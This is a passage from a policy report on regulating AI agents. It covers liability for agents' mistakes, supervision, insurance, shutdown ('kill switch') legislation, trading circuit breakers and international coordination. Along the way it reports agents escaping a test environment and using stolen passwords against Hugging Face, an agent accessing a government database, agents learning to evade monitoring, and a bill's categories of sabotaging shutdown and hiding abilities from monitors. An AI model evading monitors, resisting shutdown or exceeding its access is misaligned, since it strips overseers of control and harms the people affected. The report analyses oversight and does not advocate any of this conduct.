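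Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data protection. They argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that a company has to technically restrict the agent from going beyond what the company expects. On this reading, the law already requires some limits on autonomy, even though no statute lists them.

The duties are also less strict in practice. Data protection and British financial regulation require companies to achieve certain outcomes, and in theory it doesn't matter why a company fails. But regulators tend to be lenient with companies that followed their guidance, and even good precautions only reduce a risk. Reed and colleagues call this standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation. A hotel could therefore be fully responsible for its agent and still receive a light penalty for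 an isolated failure.

### Why supervision after the fact may come too late

Regulators traditionally examine what went wrong, look for a pattern and tell the whole industry how to avoid the same problem. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents. An agent may behave differently the next time it faces the same situation, so regulators can't reliably predict from one violation what it or similar agents will do. If an agent breaks a rule once in 200 attempts on average, a regulator that repeats the situation 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no violation (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61).

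The prospect of punishment can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A bank that monitors its agents closely collects evidence that a regulator could use against it, and that evidence may reveal breaches of several laws at once. If the bank monitors very little, it can plausibly claim that it did not know about them. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies will prefer not to know if the information arrives too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish responsibility.

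Harm can also spread across an industry before anyone reviews it. Agents from different firms may follow similar strategies because they run on similar models, and in financial markets they could all sell at once. Each firm's records might look normal, so a regulator that examined the firms separately a year later would miss the pattern unless it combined their data.

Later supervision can still prevent some harm, though. Just as the possibility of a speeding fine slows drivers, penalties after an incident can persuade companies to limit their agents before the next one, provided that a regulator can trace the harm and the penalty is large enough. Reed and colleagues accept that required outcomes, guidance and duties to manage risk are still suitable tools, but they want regulators to apply them earlier and to more companies.

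### Proposed remedies

Reed and colleagues would extend regulation to the companies that supply the agents. The lightest way to do this is through contracts. The FCA already requires financial firms to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator, and give it access to data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. AI suppliers may resist making similar promises because they cannot predict everything their agents will do. A small hotel would also have less bargaining power than a bank.

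A stronger method would regulate the supplier itself. The British Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten confidence in the financial system. The company must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with various scenarios and take part in incident exercises. These rules are designed for failures such as cloud outages and do not limit what an agent may do. Foreign governments may also object when Britain regulates their companies.

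For decisions that have no agreed measure of quality, Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should do at least as well as a human in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already uses a similar standard, the "careful and competent" human driver. A court could apply the test to an AI agent's hotel booking by asking experienced travel agents whether they would have booked the same room.

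This standard works better for one agent than for many. Suppose 1,000 human travel agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will make it on a typical day, and rarely more than 20. A thousand copies of one model could have the same error rate but all make the mistake on the same day, once in 100 days. The average is the same, but on that day 1,000 customers have the same problem and may all need the same few hotel rooms.

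Reed and colleagues also want supervisors to observe agents while they run, with access to logs and test results, clear routes for raising problems and possibly the authority to suspend an agent. Regulators do not have enough people for this, so AI systems would do most of the work. The Mills Review, a study for the FCA, recommended that the regulator develop such a system and use it to look for patterns across firms.

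AI supervisors could miss the same problems as the agents they supervise, particularly if they run on the same model. Reed and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may teach agents to get around monitoring. METR had trouble with the agents that analysed the Hugging Face transcripts, so an FCA system would need people to check at least a random sample of its work.

Microsoft funded the research and supplies AI services that the proposed rules would cover, so the main recommendation is not obviously in its interest. But Reed and colleagues also suggest that large AI providers, instead of the regulator, might have to analyse risks across an industry, because they employ the necessary experts. That would give providers considerable influence over what the regulator sees.

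### When two agents cause a loss together

Suppose the traveller asks for a hotel room with free cancellation. The hotel's agent offers a "flexible" room for 300 euros, payable on arrival. On the hotel's price list, "flexible" means guests can change their dates but must pay even if they cancel. The traveller's agent takes the word to mean free cancellation and accepts. The traveller later cancels, and the hotel demands the 300 euros.

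Both agents kept to the permissions in their software, and the loss came from the combination of what each was allowed to do. The hotel's agent could offer any rate on the list, and the traveller's agent could accept any room within the budget that it judged refundable.

**The hotel's claim against the traveller.** The hotel would have to prove that the agent's acceptance bound the traveller to these terms. The signed permission to spend up to 500 euros would help its case. Reed and colleagues cite a model law from the United Nations commission on trade law, which makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the traveller's agent had written "my client needs free cancellation", the hotel ought to have noticed the mistake.

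But if only the hotel's agent read that message, a court would have to decide whether the hotel counts as knowing its contents. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led two parties' software to trade at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer had known, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held the exchange liable for cancelling the trades. That test suits software with fixed rules, but it would be of little use for an agent that interprets each message afresh, because its programmer cannot know in advance what it will agree to.

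**The traveller's claim against the hotel.** The traveller could argue that the hotel used a misleading description or left out key information. This is probably the traveller's best claim because the hotel chose the word and knew what it meant. The hotel would reply that its price list explained the term and that a careful customer would have checked. Courts applying consumer law usually consider how an average consumer would understand an offer, and they have little experience of deciding how an average agent would understand one.

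**The traveller's claim against the travel company.** The traveller would need to show that the company broke a promise in its contract or failed to take reasonable care. A required field for cancellation terms would have exposed the misunderstanding, so leaving it out might count as careless. The traveller must also prove that the failure caused the loss, which in an English civil court usually means showing that it more likely than not did so. If the complaint is that the company provided no payment screen, and travellers notice only half of such mistakes on one, the chance that a screen would have prevented the loss is 50%, which does not meet that standard.

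**A claim against the developer** would be the hardest to win. The traveller probably has no contract with the developer and would have to show that the model was defective or that the developer was careless. The developer could answer that it did not know the hotel's vocabulary, and that the same model interprets "flexible" correctly in most tests. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require proof of carelessness. But it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would not compensate someone who had lost only money.

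The cause of the loss is fairly clear in this case. If either agent had defined "flexible", the traveller would not have lost the money, so each agent's failure to do so was a necessary cause. Fault is harder to establish when each agent acted as its deployer allowed. Courts can sometimes hold several parties each liable for the whole loss and leave them to divide it among themselves. The victim then does not have to work out each party's share, but must still prove that each party was at fault.

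The cause is also harder to prove with a large group, such as the thousand agents that each hold ten rooms in Lisbon until the last day. A hotel with 40 empty rooms could identify the four or five agents that had booked them. But a traveller who found the whole city full could not blame any single agent, because the other 999 would still have held 9,990 rooms. Each deployer could truthfully say that its own agent made almost no difference.

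The evidence may also be incomplete. The travel company and the hotel each hold one side of the negotiation, and the developer's records may show only the text that went into and out of its model. If the hotel kept no log, the traveller might be unable to prove which word the hotel's agent had used. A law can reduce the advantage of keeping poor records by having courts assume that missing evidence would have counted against the party that failed to produce it. For example, the Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

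Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the agent primarily responsible, but would also consider what each supplier contributed to the risk, what it knew about the risk and what it could have done to prevent it. That is fairer to the hotel than making it pay for a weakness in someone else's model. But investigating what four companies knew would cost far more than the 300 euros lost.

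### Would liability and insurance limit autonomy?

Liability can limit autonomy without a rule that does so directly, because a company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The test for whether an approval step is worthwhile, *p* × *c* × *L* > *t*, compares the average loss it prevents with the cost of asking. A company counts only the part of the loss *L* that it expects to pay. If that share is *s*, and the company bears the whole cost of asking, it will add the step only if

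*p* × *c* × *s* × *L* > *t*.

A payment screen for the Lisbon room saves an average of 3 euros per booking, but few people sue over 300 euros. If the travel company expects to compensate one harmed customer in ten, the screen saves it only 30 cents per booking. If the screen also loses the company 50 cents per booking because some customers abandon their purchase, the company will leave it out.

Legislators can raise *s* by making claims easier. Interface's proposal to shift liability towards developers as agents become more autonomous would raise *s* for developers. Regulators such as the CMA can also raise *s* by ordering refunds, because customers then do not have to sue individually.

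Insurance could turn the threat of liability into specific limits on agents. An insurer might charge a company less if its agent had a spending cap, a log and an approval step for irreversible payments. Insurers would prefer limits they could verify, so they would probably give a larger discount for a prepaid card than for a promise of careful supervision. The company would then have a financial reason to limit its agents even if nobody had ever made a claim against it.

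Insurers need to estimate how often agents fail and how much each failure costs, which is difficult when the models change every few months. Insurers also need failures to be mostly independent. If 1,000 customers' agents ran on the same model, one fault could produce 1,000 claims on the same day. An insurer could respond by charging much more, capping payouts or excluding agents from its policies.

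Liability is also less effective when a loss exceeds what the company owns. A start-up with assets of 100,000 euros would lose the same amount whether its mistake cost 100,000 euros or 10 million. Many countries make drivers buy insurance for this reason, and a legislature could also require insurance for companies that deploy agents with access to large payments or sensitive systems.

The financial pressure is therefore strongest where losses are large, easy to trace and likely to fall on one solvent company, such as a bank whose agents transfer money. It is much weaker for small losses spread across many customers and for harm that hundreds of agents each contribute to a little. It is weakest for someone who runs OpenClaw at home without insurance, because the hotel in Lisbon would first have to find out whose agent it had dealt with.

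## Can a regulator stop agents that are already running?

A government needs shutdown power to stop agents that are already doing harm, because the threat of liability does not stop them. Shutdown power is the legal authority to order a company to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system. Legislators in the United States and Britain proposed such powers in 2026. Stock exchanges have had similar powers for years, because trading programs can lose millions of dollars before a person notices.

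### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A small travel company that runs an agent would have no duties, but the developer of the agent's model probably would.

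Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these four actions, but only after determining that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

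Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

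The last of these is very broad. An agent that booked extra hotel rooms as a precaution might meet the definition, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. But a company earning $73 billion a year would make $200 million a day, ten times the maximum emergency penalty. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

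The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to that attack. However, the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The exclusion may cover the attack, which began in a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not offer to anyone. A government lawyer could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left, but the company would reply that the test was still "structured".

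The bill remains in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which would help him if he had to reintroduce it.

### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down whole data centres as well as individual AI systems (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, 2026). He drafted it with a campaign group, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs from several parties.

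| | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Large companies that offer the most expensive models | Data centres, and AI systems they make available to many people in Britain or to essential services |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise an important network and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
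| Preparation | Technical ability to stop the system | Equipment, a secure line to ministers and regular drills |
| Checks on the order | Report to Congress; reconsideration by the Secretary; appeal to a federal court | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court relief, including compensation, if ministers step in to enforce the rules |
| Restarting | No set procedure | Incident report and preventive measures before a data centre resumes work |

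British ministers could act before the worst harm occurred, whereas the US government would have to wait for an incident. The British power could also apply to a downloaded model if the model ran in a British data centre and enough people or essential services used it.

The House of Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, as recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a version in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

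The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI in September. The Cabinet Office's view was that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). Blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks a switch in one country would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and control of the infrastructure, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor (*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, 2026).

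This objection is good when an attack on Britain comes from servers abroad, but weaker when the agents run in a British data centre, because ministers could at least stop attacks being launched from Britain.

The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the amendment, interprets it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, demand tests and impose sanctions. The wider bill faced a major vote on 24 November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

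### From the first alarm to the last running copy

Suppose people use 100,000 booking agents, and a hostile message starts to spread among them. Any agent that reads it buys non-refundable rooms at one hotel and passes the message on. If the number of affected agents doubles every ten minutes, it grows from one to about 1,000 in 100 minutes.

Before a regulator can stop the agents, someone has to notice what they are doing. If all the agents ran on one developer's servers, that developer could see thousands of similar purchases. If they were spread across several developers, each would see only part of the pattern. A foreign company might have no duty to report anything to the US government, and nobody would have central records of agents running on downloaded models. The first warning might then come from a bank. A report 15 days later would help investigators but come far too late to stop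 the spread.

Officials then have to decide whether the law allows an order. The Kill Switch Act sets a damage threshold of $100 million. At $300 a room, the agents would have to waste money on more than 333,000 rooms to reach it. The Act appears to apply this threshold to each AI system separately. If agents running on three developers' models caused $40 million in damage per model, no system would reach the threshold, even though the total would be $120 million. Officials could rely on the broader definition of escaping control, but they would have to show that it applied to each system and send each company its own order. They would need a foreign government's help to enforce an order against a company with no business in the United States. For a downloaded model, there may be no company to send the order to.

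Running agents are easiest to stop when they use a hosted model. The developer does not need a list of them, because none can keep planning once the developer's servers stop responding. This also stops the 99% of agents that have done nothing wrong. Agent identifiers could help the developer suspend only the affected accounts. Some copies of the model may run on a partner's servers, as Anthropic's models do on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a regulator's order has to reach those companies too. If anyone can download a model, nobody can list all its copies, and deleting the original does not delete the others.

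A provider can quickly shut down a model it hosts. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

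But stopping the model does not stop everything its agents have started. If an agent had written a separate program that booked a room every hour, the program would keep running after the agent stopped. A payment already on its way to the hotel would still arrive. The harness and memory of an OpenClaw agent are on the user's computer, so the user could connect them to another company's model and continue. An effective order would therefore have to cover programs, passwords and payments as well as models.

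Stopping most of the agents may also achieve little. If an order stopped 900 of the 1,000 affected agents, the number would return to 1,000 after log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 33 minutes. Developers could use that time to filter out the message, but only if they already knew what it looked like.

The last problem is that people and services depend on the agents. A traveller can book by hand, but a hospital that uses the same model to schedule operations needs a replacement immediately. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government would consider requiring companies to be able to switch such services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Switching is harder when several companies' agents work together, because one company's backup may not work with another's. Stopping a model in the United States can also cut off customers abroad who had no say in the decision.

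### Two failures in automated trading

Financial regulators have dealt with fast, interacting programs for longer than other regulators have. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed what followed in a joint report that September.

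High-frequency traders, whose software may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The high volume led the selling program to sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The contract's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

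An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. But the panic had already spread to shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier, with some shares selling for a cent and others for as much as $100,000.

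Much of the crash resembled joint harm, because the mutual fund company was allowed to sell and the high-frequency traders were allowed to resell. But the cause was still in dispute years later. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. Bringing that case took almost five years, even though investigators had detailed trading records.

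The loss at Knight Capital, a large American broker, began with a software error inside the firm. On 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused function. The new software reused a signal that had once switched that function on, so the eighth server ran it and sent millions of orders to the market while handling 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million.

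The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes several missed chances to stop this. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as an alarm. The account that accumulated the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders. When staff tried to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to send bad orders too. With a switch that cut Knight off from the exchanges, staff could have stopped the orders without first understanding the fault.

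### How trading safeguards work

In November 2010, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes.

Price bands limit how far a single share's price can move. For a large company's share, the exchanges take the average price over the previous five minutes and generally allow trades within 5% of it. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

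Market-wide halts apply to all US shares at once. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts do not apply late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. In 2010 the threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the flash crash did not quite reach it.

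Since January 2018, European rules have also required firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders at every trading venue. A firm must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Without that record, it could stop a faulty program only by stopping all of them.

### Did the safeguards work?

The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence that a very short halt can help, although buyers might have returned without it. Market-wide halts paused US trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the exchanges' own review found that they had worked as intended. Prices still fell, and the S&P 500 closed 12% down on 16 March. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because investors were reacting to real news and a pause only gives them time to think.

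Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading, so the prices of several funds fell far below the value of their holdings. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Investors may have rushed to sell before trading stopped. On the rule's fourth day in use, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night.

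Checks on individual firms have a mixed record. The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed to follow it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, and the other $189 billion went to a program that sold shares gradually. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales, which had briefly pushed down prices across Europe. The safeguards together stopped more than 99% of the order, though none was enough alone. The trader had been able to dismiss on-screen warnings without reading them all, and British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

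The safeguards can fail too. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes price bands made Berkshire Hathaway's main shares appear to lose more than 99% of their value. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading in about 40 securities and cancelled the mistaken trades.

### Which conditions do agents meet?

Exchanges can halt trading because they already control access to the market, see every order and measure prices continuously. These conditions hold in only some of the places where agents operate on the open internet.

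| Condition | In stock trading | For agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed firms | Only authorised firms can send orders directly, and the exchange knows which firm sent each one | Large developers and payment companies are identifiable; people who run agents at home may not be |
| A central venue | A limited number of exchanges match orders and can refuse them | Hosted models and booking platforms can refuse requests; agents can also contact each other directly |
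| A measurable danger signal | Price, updated continuously | Spending and cancellations are easy to count; deception and stolen data are not |
| One authority | One regulator can approve common rules for all of a country's exchanges | Different regulators cover payments, privacy and security, and none covers every country |

A common rule matters even when every venue is well run. In the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, so orders went to venues with fewer buyers.

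The conditions are much easier to meet on a booking platform. Its operator could register every agent and pause reservations in a city if agents suddenly made ten times as many as usual. The threshold would cause some false alarms, for example when Lisbon hosted a cup final, but a five-minute pause would do little harm. Payment companies could apply a similar rule to purchases by identified agents, including those that run on downloaded models.

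A halt of this kind would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents needed no payments and a count of messages would not have shown that they were using stolen passwords. The companies that host models are better placed to stop such agents, but they would need a signal as clear as a price to know when to act. The nearest equivalent is a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, but it can miss things and is less reliable than an exchange's price feed.

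### Sudden outages

A shutdown may harm businesses more than the incident that caused it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping a business running after a shutdown order. When an exchange halts trading, investors keep what they own, and most can wait 15 minutes. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave both the old and new systems unusable.

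Whether an order is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and how much of it the order can prevent. If the alarm is genuine with probability *q*, the order would prevent a share *f* of the harm *H*, and the outage costs *D*, officials should stop the system if

*q* × *f* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose the harm would be $10 billion and the outage would cost $50 million. An order that could prevent 90% of the harm would be justified if the alarm had more than about a 0.6% chance of being genuine. If most of the agents ran abroad and the order could prevent only 10% of the harm, that chance would have to exceed 5%. The British government's objection therefore means that a shutdown order needs stronger evidence, but the order could still be worth issuing.

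Supporters of shutdown power also have practical ways to reduce *D*. A regulator can order a system slowed or one ability disabled before ordering a full shutdown. The British amendment would require regular drills, which could reveal a missing backup before an emergency. A regulator could go further and require every critical service to show that it can run for a day without its usual model.

### Misuse of shutdown power

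A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes or to favour a competitor. The order against Anthropic shows why companies worry about this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) points out that the order came after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, though this does not prove that the earlier dispute caused the order.

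Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a "fragile truce".

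Lieu's office cites the same case in support of the bill, because the government had to rely awkwardly on an export law. A dedicated law would at least define the grounds for an order, require a report to Congress and let a company appeal. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The bill offers only part of that protection. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The company can go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no expiry date for the order. If orders expired automatically after, say, 14 days, the government would have to justify a longer shutdown.

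The bill's definition of a covered incident probably would not have allowed the order against Anthropic, because researchers had bypassed the safeguards and the model had not escaped anyone's control. But the bill would leave the export law in place, so a government that could not meet the bill's conditions could still use that law.

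## Do limits need international agreement, and can states reach one?

A national order can affect people far outside the country that issues it. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, people worldwide lost access to them for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The order worked because an American company controlled the models. The United States has no similar power over an agent on a Chinese company's servers, and most countries have no such power over any leading developer.

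Supporters of international rules expect this gap to matter more as agents do more business across borders. Others think governments should first use the powers they already have.

### Why national limits may not be enough

Suppose a Canadian traveller uses a Singapore travel company, and the company's agent, which runs on an American model, books a hotel in Lisbon. If the agent sends the traveller's passport number to the wrong hotels, the privacy laws of several countries may apply. A Portuguese regulator can demand the hotel's log but needs help from Singapore to get the travel company's. Even a booking within Portugal can cross a border, because the agent may use a tool or store a record on a foreign server. *从管模型到管行为* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网, observes that a country can host a model at home but can hardly keep an agent's whole chain of actions there.

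Foreign AI agents can also enter a country's computer systems when nobody there chose to use those agents. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Rules for Australian companies that deploy agents would not have prevented this.

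States may also use agents against one another. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva (2025) imagine one state using an agent to break into networks and another using one to defend them. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks succeed more often, and the defending agent might learn that striking back works better than blocking. Their exchanges could then escalate into a conflict that neither government intended. Either government could restrict its own agent to passive defence, but this would be risky unless the other did the same.

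Strict rules may also drive business abroad. If Britain required a payment screen for every booking and Singapore did not, customers who disliked the extra step might use companies in Singapore. Both governments might prefer that every agent ask before paying, yet each would have a reason to relax its own rule. A country can reduce this pressure by applying its rules to every company that sells to its residents, as the EU AI Act does. Its own companies could still lose customers in other countries, but foreign competitors would have no advantage in its domestic market.

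No single country can easily test how all these agents interact. Suppose 20 countries each have ten widely used agents, and each country tests its own ten against one another. Together they would test

20 × (10 × 9 ÷ 2) = 900

pairs, out of 19,900 possible pairs among all 200 agents. The tests would miss more than 95% of the pairs, including every pair from different countries. A country could also test foreign agents that are on sale to its residents, but it would need their developers' help to test an agent before release.

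Incidents are also scattered across countries. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, points out in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026) that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every new pattern. If a fault caused 60 incidents a year, spread evenly over 20 countries, each country would see three. A regulator that investigated only after ten similar reports would wait more than three years, or two months if countries shared their reports.

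### The case for acting nationally first

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. UN News's *'The science is here'* reports estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The American and Chinese governments could therefore limit most of the world's most capable agents through their own laws, without a treaty.

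National laws are also quicker to make and easier to correct. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, whereas diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty. If a legislature defines "agent" badly, it can amend the definition the next year. Changing a treaty usually requires the consent of the states that joined it, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months.

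A third argument is about who is responsible. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the attack on Hugging Face was a failure of corporate oversight, and object that the UN panel treated it mainly as a failure of the model. They think the panel gave too little weight to corporate liability, a proven remedy. National courts and regulators hold companies liable, so on this view they can act now, without first settling how to control highly capable AI.

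But if every country acts alone, most of the world depends on decisions made in Washington and Beijing. People outside the United States had no say in the June order. A small country can keep a product off its market, but the developer may not care about losing a small market. National action is enough for limits that one company can enforce on its own agents, such as a spending cap. It works less well for incidents and interactions that involve companies in several countries, because no single government can obtain all the records.

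### Proposals for agents from different countries

Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva say that AI companies mostly test their own agents, and that no framework requires or enables them to test how their agents behave with a competitor's. One of their three proposals is to set up secure, neutral sandboxes where models from different providers can interact.

In such a sandbox, a travel agent built on one developer's model could negotiate 1,000 bookings with a hotel agent built on another developer's. Each developer could connect its model through a hosted service without handing it over. The testers could make the hotel fully booked, make its price list ambiguous or plant a hostile message, then record which combinations of models overspend or pass the message on.

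The number of combinations is manageable if testers concentrate on the models. Ten leading models form 45 pairs, plus ten more in which a model is paired with a copy of itself. When a developer releases a new version, testers would need to repeat only the ten combinations that include it. But two agents on the same model can have different tools and instructions, and some failures appear only in large groups, so good results would not guarantee that every agent built on those models is safe.

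SIPRI's researchers suggest that three bodies could coordinate the tests: the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the international network of government AI safety institutes, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The choice would affect who takes part. China and the United States both belong to the ITU, but China was not a founding member of the network of institutes. An industry group could start soonest, but it would be testing its own members' products.

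The second proposal is a set of norms for dealings between agents, which Boulanin and colleagues call a "social contract" but do not draft. It might require an agent to identify itself, to stop contacting another agent when told to, and never to ask another agent for something its own principal has forbidden. Some of these norms could spread through technical standards, since a booking platform can enforce them without a treaty. Others depend on how the models behave, and a model may not follow written rules.

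Their third proposal is to discuss interactions between agents in existing talks about AI instead of starting new talks. They also remind governments that those in charge of defence, laboratories and infrastructure can choose not to deploy agents.

In *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, Signé and Yee Amezaga (2026) examine how agents strain existing rules and what practical oversight would involve. According to 虎嗅网's account of the article, written for the American think tank Brookings, they recommend checks at several points while an agent is running, with monitoring, logs, ways to escalate problems and remedies for people harmed. They also want affected groups to help write the rules. If a city used an agent to assess benefit claims, for example, claimants would have a say alongside the city and the software company. They further recommend aligning national standards so that companies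 don't need a different version of their agent for every country.

Aligned standards are the easiest of these to agree on, because companies save money when countries accept the same log format or identifier. Giving affected people a voice in another country's rules is harder. In the Chinese account, permissions could also specify jurisdictions. The traveller's permission might allow the agent to pay in Portugal but not to send the passport number outside the EU. The harness could then block a transfer to a server outside the EU, provided it had the server's location.

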